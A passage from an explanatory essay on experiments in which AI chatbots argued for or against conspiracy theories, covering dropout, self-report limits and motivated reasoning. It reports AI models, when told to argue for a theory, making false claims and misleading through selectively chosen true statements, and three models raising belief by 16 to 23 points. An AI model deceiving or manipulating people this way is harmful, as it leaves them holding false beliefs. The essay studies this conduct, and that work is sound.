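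Requiring the AI to be accurate helped a great deal. In the third experiment, about 6% of its claims for the theories were false, down from 23% in the second. In about 15% of the conversations where the AI was supposed to argue for a theory, it didn't, and belief in the theory fell. But when it did argue for the theory, it still raised belief about two thirds as much as it had earlier. A person can draw a false conclusion from true statements if the speaker picks the suggestive ones and leaves out the context.

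The fourth experiment compared four leading models from different companies. Three raised belief by 16 to 23 points when they argued for a theory. The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, mostly refused to argue for the theory and often argued against it instead, so belief fell by 14 points. Developers can therefore build a capable model that resists this kind of misuse.

Participants in the fourth experiment also wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation. The share who would publish a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points when the AI had argued against it, and rose by no more than 9 points with any model when the AI had argued for it. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately believe. If so, a false theory that an AI has made more convincing might spread less than the change in belief suggests,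 though nobody published these posts.

These participants all started unsure. Costello and colleagues point out that the experiments don't show whether an AI could raise doubts in firm skeptics or entrench people who already believe.

### Who took part and what they reported

Nearly all of these participants were Americans who answer surveys for pay. The 2024 effect also appeared, at 11 points, in a sample from a supplier whose respondents are less attentive, so it doesn't depend on unusually careful people. But none of the samples represents believers who would never agree to the conversation. Costello, Pennycook and Rand think it unlikely that many entrenched believers would choose to talk with such a chatbot, and they don't know whether it would work on people who are active in conspiracy groups. In the experiment on the first attempt to kill Trump, 32 people dropped out after being assigned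 to discuss their suspicions with the AI, compared with three of those assigned to the unrelated conversation. The researchers counted the dropouts as unmoved. People can leave more easily outside a paid study, and probably do so more often.

The outcome is also a self-reported rating, which people might lower out of politeness to the AI or to please the researchers. If that explained the effect, telling people that the AI was meant to change their minds should have made it larger, but it made little difference. Politeness also doesn't easily explain why the effect lasted two months. There is less evidence about behavior. In the second 2024 experiment, people said they would be more likely to ignore or unfollow social media accounts that promoted their theory, but their intentions to join protests did not clearly change. The researchers did not observe their later behavior.

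Averages also don't show that some people hardly moved. Almost three quarters of those who discussed their theory in the first 2024 experiment still rated it at or above the midpoint. Some may have had reasons they never typed in or may have distrusted the AI, and others may have wanted to go on believing, but the ratings don't show which explanation applies to whom.

### Whether success counts against motivated reasoning

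Costello, Pennycook and Rand think their results cast doubt on theories that explain conspiracy beliefs mainly by people's needs and motives. They say believers may simply not have heard good enough counterevidence, though they accept that motives may play some part. The results refute the claim that wishing makes conspiracy believers immune to evidence, but don't rule out motivated reasoning, because a motivated believer like Owen would also move, from 67% to 50%.

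Kunda's theory predicts that a motivated believer would also be persuaded, because an AI that refutes one reason after another leaves him with little to build a case from. So we would expect these conversations to succeed if believers had been honestly misinformed, and also if they had been motivated but needed a justification.

The size of the change is more informative, though still ambiguous. A fall from 80 to 64 divides the odds by a little over two. If the evidence against these theories is as strong as the researchers believe, someone who trusted the AI and had no other reasons to believe the theory should have moved much further. Wanting the theory to be true could explain the shortfall, but so could distrust of the AI, and people who trusted AI less did move less. People who called the theory important to them also moved less, perhaps because they wanted it to be true or because they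 knew more arguments for it than they had written down.

If believers had a strong wish that blocked each new piece of evidence, they should move less than people who are unsure. A rough comparison suggests that they don't. In the first of the 2026 experiments on arguing for and against a theory, people who started near the midpoint fell by about 12 points, which divides their odds by about 1.6. The odds of the 2024 believers fell by at least as large a factor. The comparison is rough because the models and the theories differed. It also can't detect a wish like Owen's, which raised his belief before the conversation began and would not make him respond less to each new argument.

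To detect that kind of wish, researchers would have to find people who are equally sure of a theory and trust the AI equally, and ask them beforehand whether they would be pleased or sorry to learn that the theory was false. If both groups gave the same reasons and heard the same answers, but those who would be sorry still believed the theory more afterward, distrust and missing evidence could not easily explain the difference.
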